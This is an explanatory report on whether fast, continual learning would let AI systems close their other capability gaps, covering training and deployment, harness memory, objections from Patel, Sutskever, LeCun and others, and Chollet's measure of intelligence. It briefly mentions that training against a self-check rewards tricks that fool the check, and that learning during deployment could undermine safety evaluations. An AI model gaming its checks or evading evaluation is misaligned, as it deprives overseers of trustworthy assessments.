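# Fast learning and continual learning as the capability that would let AI close its other gaps

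## How AI models are trained, fixed and used

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, using patterns it has extracted from an enormous body of existing text. A company trains the model, stops the training and puts the result on sale. From then on the model normally stays the same, even if people use it and correct it every day for months. Such a model lacks *continual learning*, the ability to improve from a sequence of experiences while keeping what was useful from earlier ones. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, many researchers regard this lack as a big obstacle to truly general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. To judge whether it matters that much, we need to know what a model does learn, at which stage, and where it stores what it learns.

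### From training to replacement

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a convenient example because it was released and replaced within about ten weeks in 2026. Like almost every leading language model, it is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a *weight*, and the weights store what the model has learned. Training runs examples through the network and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

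The first and most expensive stage is *pretraining*. The network works through billions or trillions of examples, and for a language model the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fable 5.1's training data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and material that other AI models generated for the purpose, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model. Its knowledge ends at June 2026. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, but does not yet behave like an assistant.

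Further training changes that. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often work out the score, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. A developer can then let the model try a very large number of problems without anyone grading the attempts. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for training an already trained model further on new data, such as a collection of X-ray images. Anthropic used further training to make Fable 5.1 an assistant whose conduct fits a written statement of values that the company calls a constitution.

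Developers alternate this training with tests. Anthropic saves copies of a model, called snapshots, at several points and tests more than one of them. For some tests of dangerous knowledge, it used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what a model can do. Anthropic bases its final risk judgement mainly on the version it sells.

After training, developers freeze the model's weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, where *deployment* is the period in which people use the finished model. Freezing is useful because customers get the same model that testers evaluated, so the test results hold until the next version. All customers also share one set of weights. Even Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to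 vetted organisations, has the same weights as Fable 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards.

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model again after release, so it is not permanently fixed. Outsiders know little about how often developers do this. But the fine-tuning happens in separate steps, not during the conversations in which people use the model.

Users mostly see improvement when a new version replaces the old one. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives scores of 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test. On a test of simulated robotics, the scores were 27.6%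 and 64.9%. Customers had to switch to Fable 5.2 to get these gains, because Fable 5.1 itself had not improved.

### What a corrected assistant keeps

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to the person using it. It does this through its *context window*, which contains everything it can take into account at a given moment, including the conversation so far, any instructions and the files it has opened. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList. Transformer equates two million tokens with about 25 novels. A model often does a task better when the window contains a few worked examples or some feedback, which researchers call *in-context learning*. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it on a broad range of tasks in 2020.

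The model on its own only produces output. The software around it, the *harness*, assembles the text for the context window, carries out the actions specified in that output (opening a file, running a test) and stores notes between conversations. Some writers call this software scaffolding.

Suppose a programmer at a small firm works with a coding assistant. In the firm's project, code that answers requests from other programs belongs in one folder. The assistant puts a new piece of this code somewhere else, and the programmer objects.

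The user's one-sentence objection stays in the context window for the rest of that session, so the assistant moves the file and puts the next five where they belong. But Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every session in Claude Code, its coding assistant, begins with a fresh context window. Unless something carries the correction over, the assistant may make the same mistake in the next session. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, that keeps making the same mistake in a user's code after a hundred corrections.

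The harness can carry corrections over from one session to the next. When a session starts, Claude Code loads a file of instructions that the programmer writes and notes that the assistant writes for itself based on corrections. Anthropic advises users to add a line to the first file when the assistant makes the same mistake a second time. With such a line in place, our programmer should rarely have to complain about the folder again. The mistake can still recur because both the file and the notes are only more text in the context window, which the assistant usually follows but doesn't have to. It follows long files less reliably, and if two notes contradict each other, it may pick one arbitrarily. The harness also loads only the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of the assistant's own notes. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and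 tattoos clues on his body.

The programmer's corrections don't change the model's weights, even after the hundredth. A correction can reach the weights of a later model indirectly, since the training data for recent Claude models may include user feedback, bug reports and conversations that users have explicitly released for training, according to Anthropic's model summaries (2026). This is little help to the programmer, because the correction arrives months later, if at all, as one item in a very large dataset. Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 knowledge cutoff as its predecessor, so a complaint from September may well have come too late for it. The developer also has little reason to train the model to follow this programmer's arrangement, since one set of weights serves everybody and most users arrange their folders differently.

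The team behind *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve over a series of jobs, writes the general situation as a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for what the harness stores, e for the latest experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into a change. The counter n goes up by one with each update. For a released model θₙ₊₁ equals θₙ, so anything the assistant keeps from the programmer's complaint has to be in s. The same team cautions that although stored state lets an agent resume its work, it does not by itself show that the agent has become any better at that work.

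### Speed, retention and transfer

Whether the assistant "learned" where the files go therefore has no single answer, because the word covers at least three abilities. Speed is reaching a given level of skill from few examples or trials. Retention is still having the skill later, after other work and other lessons. Transfer is using the skill on tasks unlike those it was learned on. *Continual Learning Exam* makes nearly the same distinctions when it examines whether agents acquire, retain and reuse knowledge from one assignment to the next.

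A system can have any one of these without the other two. The coding assistant without notes can have only speed. It learns a rule from a single sentence but forgets it by morning, and even during the session it may fail to extend the rule and keep putting the tests for the relocated code in the old place.

A system can retain what it has learned without being able to learn quickly. One example is a chess program that has to play millions of games against itself before it plays well. Once its training stops, it will play equally well ten years later. It cannot play draughts, and learning draughts would take millions more games.

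Transfer without fast learning or retention is less familiar, but a pretrained language model comes close to it when its developer trains it further on something new. Pretraining is slow, but what the model learns transfers to many tasks, such as translating letters, explaining tax rules and writing programs. The new training can overwrite much of that learning, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

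The case for learning as the decisive ability depends on speed, retention and transfer. A system needs to learn fast to fill its gaps *soon*, retain what it learned to keep them filled, and transfer what it learned to fill gaps of every kind, including ones its developers did not prepare it for. A striking performance within one session is evidence of speed, but little evidence of retention or transfer. The three also partly depend on each other. A person who learns to run a laboratory builds on hundreds of earlier lessons, and a fast learner that lost each day's lessons overnight would be limited to skills it could learn in a day, plus whatever it could usefully write down.

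### The jagged profile

Current models have a *jagged profile*. They are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, and these gaps are often in tasks that look easier. In 2025, AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems of about that time still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

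In a small experiment reported in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often they set up impossible positions. In one of these, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The page had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. A novice might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the page could be used for practice.

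The three researchers expect newer models to manage this task, but their point is that such failures are hard to foresee. They attribute jaggedness to the supply of training data and tests. Models improve most where both are plentiful and stay weak at abilities that leave few traces in written text, including lifelong learning. This is a hypothesis, though it fits well with how reinforcement learning works, since a computer can check answers in programming and mathematics but mostly cannot check good judgement.

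Jaggedness affects how dangerous AI is because a harmful project usually needs several skills together, and one missing skill can stop it. Developers already rely on this. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a *new* kind of weapon, because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, calibrated its technical estimates badly, and made mistakes that only a real expert would catch. The company still restricted access to some biology capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly said in February that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control altogether, though they were improving in relevant areas.

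A gap in a model's abilities gives less protection than it seems to if a person can fill it. In an exercise with a defensive purpose, Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The experts kept a modest edge by spotting technical trade-offs that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to settle much, but the people and the model seem to have made up for some of each other's weaknesses.

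Changing the model itself can also close the gap. At present, developers do this mainly by training a successor, which they can test before deciding whether to release it. A model that learned during use might close the gap after one test and before the next.

This report examines the claim that fast, continual learning is a *keystone capability*, meaning that a system that could pick up new skills quickly, keep them and apply them widely would soon acquire most of the other abilities it lacks. If the claim is right, the gaps that now limit how useful and how dangerous AI can be would last only until someone built such a system.

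## The argument that a fast learner's gaps are all temporary

People tend to state the keystone claim in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every gap in the system's abilities is a skill that it could learn.
2. The system can get the data and feedback it needs to learn that skill.
3. It learns fast enough to close the gap soon.
4. It keeps the skill and can build further skills on it.

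It follows that no gap lasts. Some versions add an optional premise:

5. Copies of the system pool what they learn, so a gap that one copy closes soon closes for all of them.

A gap closes only if the first four premises all hold for it. The conclusion covers every gap, so a single lasting one would refute it, but that would matter little if a hundred others closed within a week. It is more useful to ask which gaps each premise holds for. "Soon" can be judged against how often developers now replace their models. Customers of Fable 5.1 waited about ten weeks for a better version. A system that took two years to learn a missing skill on the job might have no advantage over frozen models that are regularly replaced.

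### Where the argument comes from

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains an early argument of a similar kind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom held that different kinds of superintelligence would be good at different things. One made of many cooperating minds would do best at work that can be split into parts, while one of higher quality could do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. But each kind could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks. Bostrom called this their *indirect reach*. The keystone argument has the same structure, except that the AI gains the abilities it lacks by learning them rather than by building another system that has them.

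The philosophical paper *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) describes a similar argument about people. It calls general intelligence a "meta-capability" because it makes a mind better at acquiring other capabilities. Humans evolved on the African savannah and used this ability to settle deserts, tundra and oceanic islands. Klotz presents this argument to challenge it, since he doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive over millions of years. But he accepts that it gives its owner extraordinary power to achieve other ends, and the keystone argument depends only on that claim.

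Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, use a different example on their book's website. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they point out that people now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed, although their ancestors never needed to do either. They would judge how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

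The example supports the first premise well but offers little support for the third. By Klotz's dates, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and signs of symbolic thought and complex tools go back some 77,000 years. Powered flight is little more than a century old. Humans are general learners and did close the gap, but it took nearly their whole history, and no one person did it alone. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competence in any domain, given enough time and information, and argues that even a single intelligence depends on a collective that passes on knowledge and maintains institutions and incentives. The human example therefore depends in large part on the premises about keeping and sharing what individuals learn.

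Much of the recent debate draws on a version of this argument from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and write essays with him, and rated them five out of ten. It bothered him most that the rating never rose. Four paragraphs into an essay, after he had rewritten its bad drafts, a model could start making good suggestions, but what it had learned about his style was lost when the session ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise.

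He then concluded that if models could learn on the job, copies of one model would do different jobs all over the economy and combine what they learned, which people cannot do with their minds. In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the world. It might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if nobody further improved its algorithms. This differs from the better-known scenario in which AI systems write the code for smarter successors, because the improvement comes from ordinary work.

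Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar system in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever said that humans have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning to make up for it. He thought a superintelligence might start out the same way, like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows very little. Its makers would send it off to become a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever said yes.

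### Patel's dilemma about teaching skills one by one

AI companies currently close gaps more laboriously, by buying practice environments from specialised suppliers and using reinforcement learning to teach a model skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, in which case there is no point in building in these skills beforehand, or they won't, in which case artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

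Patel illustrated this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model for this would be easy to train. Patel thought the training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task there would need its own training. People are valuable, he argued, because nobody has to set up a training process for each small part of their work.

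One reply is that teaching a model skills such as Excel once is more efficient than having thousands of copies each learn them on the job, even if the copies learn well. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills and context specific to one company. Another reply is that companies are building these skills to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that companies are also teaching their models to make consultants' slides, which an automated AI researcher would not need to know how to do.

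A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggested a possibility between the two sides of the dilemma, that practising in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once deployed, without further training. If they do, the laborious approach is a way to build a fast learner rather than a substitute for one.

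The dilemma is also weaker evidence of companies' expectations than Patel suggests. If a company spends money on teaching a model to use Excel and earns it back within a year, the spending makes sense even if the company expects a fast learner in three years. At most, the spending shows that the company doesn't expect one before the investment pays off. But the dilemma does show that with a fast learner, developers could stop predicting which skills customers will need, because the system would acquire them wherever it worked.

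### Gaps that are not missing skills

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the first premise. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. LeCun said that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialised. For example, he said, they are terrible at chess compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In theory, he said, a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

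LeCun and three colleagues then developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They answer that real learners have finite time, memory and attention, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. A method does well on some problems because it makes assumptions that fit them, and the same assumptions make it do worse on others.

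This objection is correct but barely weakens the keystone argument. The theorem covers all possible problems, including countless ones that have no pattern to find and that nobody wants to solve. The gaps that matter are mostly in tasks that people already do, and people learned to do them with finite brains. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. Goldfeder and colleagues object largely to the word "general". They still want AI research to aim for systems that can adapt quickly to any useful task, and to measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes a similar view, treating skill as merely the output of intelligence.

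A more practical problem is *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. This can happen because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its weights in conflicting directions. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that an AI that learned to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist. A developer can avoid this problem by copying the model, letting one copy specialise in proteins and another in laundry, and sending each request to the right copy. The system as a whole then has neither gap, but it is now a collection of specialists, which makes the premise about pooling harder to satisfy.

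Some gaps come from missing hardware rather than missing skill. A language model with no robot cannot fold laundry, however well it understands the task. Patel suggests that lack of hardware explains less than it seems to, because people with very little training can do useful work by steering today's robots remotely. He infers that the robots are already good enough and that they lack a learner to run them. His reasoning applies only to tasks that people can do through existing robots. Work that needs more dexterous hands or better sensors than any robot has would first require new hardware.

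Legal permission is another example. A model might learn to choose medicines better than any doctor and still not be allowed to prescribe them. Sutskever expects strong economic pressure to put fast learners to work, unless regulation stops it, and thinks countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. This gap could therefore close in one country and stay open in another for decades. Learning faster would help only indirectly, for instance if a record of good results persuaded a regulator.

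A learner can also close a gap by using a tool, without learning the skill itself. No human has learned to play chess as well as a computer, but anyone can consult a chess program. Likewise, a model that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator. The first premise is more plausible if "learn" includes learning to build, borrow or operate a tool that performs the task.

### Practice without feedback, or with only one attempt

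A system also needs some way to tell whether it is doing well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described how this might work in a reply to Patel's June essay on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by judging for themselves, or hearing from a colleague, whether something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could in principle do the same. He said that AI systems learned less than people from each experience and were less reliable at checking their own work, especially since training against such a check rewards any trick that fools it. He regarded both as differences of degree and said that both were improving.

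Long tasks make feedback scarce. Patel gave the example of preparing a small company's taxes, where a model might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job properly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, arguing that tax work breaks down into small steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a field, and that a person or another AI can check most of them immediately. A model can practise the steps separately and ask the taxpayer about odd cases, as a human accountant does.

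Sutskever described another way to get feedback early. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows before the game ends that the last few moves were bad. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* similarly estimates how well a task is going partway through. Sutskever thinks better value functions would make training more efficient, but that a system could learn the same things more slowly without them.

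Both solutions work best where good parts add up to a good whole, as in a tax return, which is correct if every field is correct. A research programme can consist of competent experiments and still waste ten years because its question was not worth asking, and checking each experiment separately would not reveal that. Such skills are often called judgement, and they are hard for people to practise too. A fast learner would have the same problem, though it could at least study the records of many old research programmes whose outcomes are known.

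Some tasks allow only one attempt. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the example of winning a war in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A company could send a thousand copies of its model into a thousand offices to learn office work, but it could not send them into a thousand wars. The model would have to rely on simulations, history and related skills. How well that works depends on how realistic the simulations are. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed are among the doubters. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they discussed their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. Faster learning from experience is of little use where there is hardly any experience to learn from. But this doesn't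 show that a fast learner would be worse than people at winning wars, since most generals have also fought few wars or none.

The remaining difficulty for the second premise is knowledge that exists but that the system cannot access. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. Patel gives the example of a child who learns the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. He then imagines that each student gets only one try and leaves notes for the next, who has also never played. He argues that no student would play well on the first attempt, however good the notes became. Mowshowitz is less sure, because an AI can leave hundreds of thousands of words of notes, it can write programs as well as instructions, and a teacher can reset the same "student" as often as necessary. He says that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone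 almost perfectly.

The two disagree about whether a system can learn every skill from written notes. If Patel is right, a system that keeps only text will be unable to learn some skills, which is a reason to want one that learns in some deeper way. Such a system could learn the saxophone as the child does, provided it had an instrument and a means of playing it. Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle for a fast learner only where the learner cannot practise.

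Secrets are different, because their owners can refuse to share them. The system can learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides only if the laboratory lets it in. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicted that businesses would hesitate to depend on an AI that had months of knowledge about them, because replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee. He also predicted that AI companies might offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, or keep the best models from those who refuse. Customers with ordinary commercial secrets might well give in to that pressure, but a government laboratory with classified research probably would not.

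### How long a gap takes to close

Suppose now that a system has both a skill to learn and a way to practise it. The time it needs is roughly

T = R × d + c

where R is the number of rounds of practice that have to come one after another, d is how long a round takes, and c is the time the system spends computing what to learn from the results. Better learning reduces R, but often it can do nothing about d.

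Two made-up cases show how much this matters. In the first, the skill is operating an unfamiliar piece of software, and learning it takes 1,000 one-minute trials. Leaving aside computing time, a system that does the trials one after another closes the gap in about 17 hours. A system that learns ten times as much from each trial needs only 100 trials, which take an hour and 40 minutes. Ten copies of the slower learner could match that time by splitting the 1,000 trials, if the trials don't depend on each other and the copies can combine their results.

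The second skill is growing a plant with some desired property. Learning it takes 18 months, because it requires three six-month experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. A learner ten times as good would still need at least one whole experiment. It could save time only by needing fewer experiments, so learning the skill would take a year with two or six months with one. Ten copies of the learner could all run the first experiment at once and get a more reliable answer, but they would still have to wait six months for it.

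Spending more money can save some of this time. If the first experiment has only four plausible results, the system could start four versions of the second experiment on the same day as the first, and later discard the three it doesn't need. It would finish in a year instead of 18 months, but would run six experiments instead of three. This doesn't work if the second experiment needs seeds from the first. A good learner might also save time by finding part of the answer in old publications, measuring more in each experiment or replacing a round with a simulation, but each remaining round would still take as long as the plants need to grow.

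Most projects combine waiting with work that could be done faster. Suppose a project takes two years, 18 months of which is spent waiting for experiments. A system that did the other six months of work ten times as fast would finish in 18.6 months, saving less than a quarter of the time. Sutskever made a similar point when Patel asked him how quickly fast learners would transform the economy. He thought very rapid growth was possible, but said it was hard to know how rapid, because the world is "really big" and its parts move at different speeds.

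Computing time, c in the formula, can also be a limit. Greenblatt pointed out that if learning from few examples needs a lot of computation, a system capable of it might not become superintelligent so quickly. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs for leading AI models to soon reach about 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best people for the same amount of computation, companies would already have enough computing power to produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. Greenblatt inferred that the first systems to learn on the job will either need more examples than people do or use far more computation for each one.

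People can easily hold a fast learner to a standard that they do not meet themselves. Mowshowitz notes that an American doctor spends four years in medical school and four more in residency after college, and that in many jobs a new employee does not pay for themselves for years. A system that took 18 months to learn an occupation would be quick by comparison, but slow compared with the wait for the next model release, and slower than most readers would take "soon" to mean.

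### Keeping a skill in a changing world

The fourth premise is that a system keeps what it has learned and builds on it. This premise would have problems even if engineers solved catastrophic forgetting.

Skills go out of date. A tax assistant that has mastered this year's rules will have a new gap when the legislature changes them. Sutton and Javed draw this lesson from their big world hypothesis, which says that an agent can hold only an approximation of the world, so it has to keep updating that approximation. If they are right, each gap can be temporary, as the argument concludes, but the system may never close its last one because new gaps keep appearing. By a standard result about queues, the average number of gaps open at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each one lasts. If a job produces five new gaps a week and the system needs two weeks to close each,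 about ten are open on average. If the system learned ten times as fast, the average would be about one.

Learning times also add up when one skill depends on another. If a system has to learn chemistry before drug design, and drug design before it can plan a clinical trial, one slow stage delays everything after it. The plant experiments are an example of a slow stage. But earlier skills can also speed up learning, since a system that knows several programming languages will learn the next one faster. Which effect is stronger depends on the subject.

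Sutskever suggested that a gap might remain for economic reasons, because he expects competition to push AI companies into different specialities. One company might use so much computing power and experience to become phenomenal at litigation that another would see no point in starting from scratch. Patel objected that this seems to contradict the idea of a learner that can do any job, since the first company to have one could assign a copy to each job in the economy. Sutskever accepted that this was a valid argument but had a strong intuition that it would not happen. He gave no further reason, so his intuition is weak evidence against an argument he accepts. However, a gap that a system cannot close is different from one that nobody will pay to close, and the second kind can last for years and then close quickly once a company has a reason to close it.

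### Pooling experience across copies

Pooling knowledge across copies would make a fast learner unlike any person. Patel passed on a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised copies could do different jobs and bring back what they have learned, and the developer could periodically train a central model on all of it. Patel called this central model a "hive mind".

Pooling experience across copies might even make up for slow learning. Kokotajlo supposed that AI systems would go on needing 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something. A company with tens of thousands of copies at work could collect that data quickly. If 20,000 copies each gathered experience at a human rate, together they would have 1,000 times one person's experience in a twentieth of the time that person took. The copies could also find out from their records and from customers which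 skills were lacking, then build practice environments and train the next version. On this view, the organisation can learn fast even if each copy learns slowly. Pooling would not help with the skill of winning a war, as Kokotajlo said, nor would it shorten a series of experiments that must be done one after another.

Patel himself argued in December 2025 that pooling has diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would come across anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed that improvement might follow a *power law* in the number of copies, which means that every tenfold increase in copies removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction were one half, to take an illustrative figure, 1,000 copies would eliminate 87.5% of a single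 copy's errors. The other 999,000 copies needed to reach a million would eliminate only a further 11% of the original total.

Whether that last 11% matters depends on the job. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast agreed with Patel about consulting but thought that research and physical work have so many rare situations that even the billionth copy would see something new. If an emergency happens on one working day in a million, almost no worker would meet it in a whole career, but a million copies would meet it about once a day and could all learn from it. So the late copies add little to average performance but a good deal to reliability, and people often won't leave a machine to work alone because it isn't reliable enough.

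Identical copies also lack diversity. Sutskever said he wasn't sure how much a million copies of himself would add to a company, because good research needs people who think differently. Experience might partly solve this. Patel expects AI systems that learn from different work to differ more from each other than today's models do. But the more two copies differ, the harder it may be to merge them, particularly if they have learned conflicting things. Patel acknowledges that combining many separately updated copies into the main model is a different problem from updating one customer's copy, and may be harder, but he expects engineers to solve it in time.

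His view of how pooling would affect competition has shifted. In December 2025 he expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would soon work out how it was done and earlier advantages of this sort had not lasted. By August 2026 he thought the returns to being ahead would accelerate, because the best model gets the most demanding work and learns the most from it. The two views are compatible if rivals can copy the method but not the experience. In that case, one company's system could close a gap quickly while its competitors' systems still had it.

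### The claim that survives

The conclusion that every gap is temporary is false, or at least unsupported. Learning doesn't supply missing hardware or legal permission, and it can't shorten a six-month experiment. A task that allows only one attempt also gives the system little to learn from. A weaker claim survives these objections: *a system that learned quickly and kept what it learned would soon close those gaps where it could practise often, see reliable results quickly and get access to what it needed.* How fast other gaps closed would depend on something else, such as a growing season or a regulator, and some would not close at all.

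The weaker claim still applies to many skills. Learning the programmer's preferred folders, one laboratory's way of preparing slides or a podcast host's taste in clips seems to meet the conditions, as does much other computer work. Developers also have the least reason to teach these skills in advance, so fast learning would make the most difference to the skills that today's approach handles worst.

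The claim also helps us estimate how long a particular gap will probably last once such a system exists. We can ask how many rounds of practice the skill takes, how long each round lasts, whether the result shows if the attempt succeeded, and who controls access. These questions matter most when a project needs several skills at once. If a fast learner acquired nine of a project's ten skills in a week but the tenth depended on three successive experiments, the project would still have to wait for the experiments.

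## Intelligence defined as efficiency in acquiring skills

We usually judge an AI system by what it can already do, but the keystone argument depends on how quickly it could learn to do something else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a formula for measuring this ability as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, roughly how much new skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience.

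### How to buy a skill

Playing chess well is evidence of general ability in a person, but not necessarily in a machine. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would also work on other problems. Human players plan, search, evaluate positions and study old games, and in the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need the same abilities to win. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without them. Its engineers had written their knowledge of chess into the program, which could play nothing else.

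Engineers can give a system skill through prior knowledge, as they did for Deep Blue, or through training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game together with a good move for each, and responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master almost any video game, but it would be no better prepared for the next one. OpenAI Five is a real example. It beat top players at the game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

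Two systems with the same test score may differ greatly in what they could learn next. To compare them as learners, we also need to know what each started with, how much experience it had, and how much the test differed from what it had practiced.

### The formula

Chollet gives two versions of his formula. The simpler one asks only that a system become good enough at each task:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

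The *scope* is the set of tasks in the average. For each task, θ is the *skill threshold*, the level at which we count the task as solved, such as classifying 95% of a laboratory's slides correctly. The weight ω is how much we value reaching that level.

The terms GD, P and E are amounts of information. Chollet takes them from *algorithmic information theory*, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros contain little information, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses contains far more, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. The theory also measures how much one string helps to produce another. If you already have the first edition of a cookbook, a program that produces the second edition only needs to contain the changes.

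A skill can also be written as a program, so the same method applies. The *solution* is the shortest program that performs the task at the threshold, and we ask how much of it the learner already has.

*Priors*, P, are the share of the solution that the system can supply before training starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so containing an encyclopedia's worth of unrelated facts barely lowers a system's intelligence score.

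*Experience*, E, is the share that training supplies, added up step by step. A step counts only to the extent that it contains information relevant to the task and new to the learner. Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, while a slow learner needs all hundred. Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one. Information that a learner fails to absorb counts again when it is repeated, so E can exceed 1.

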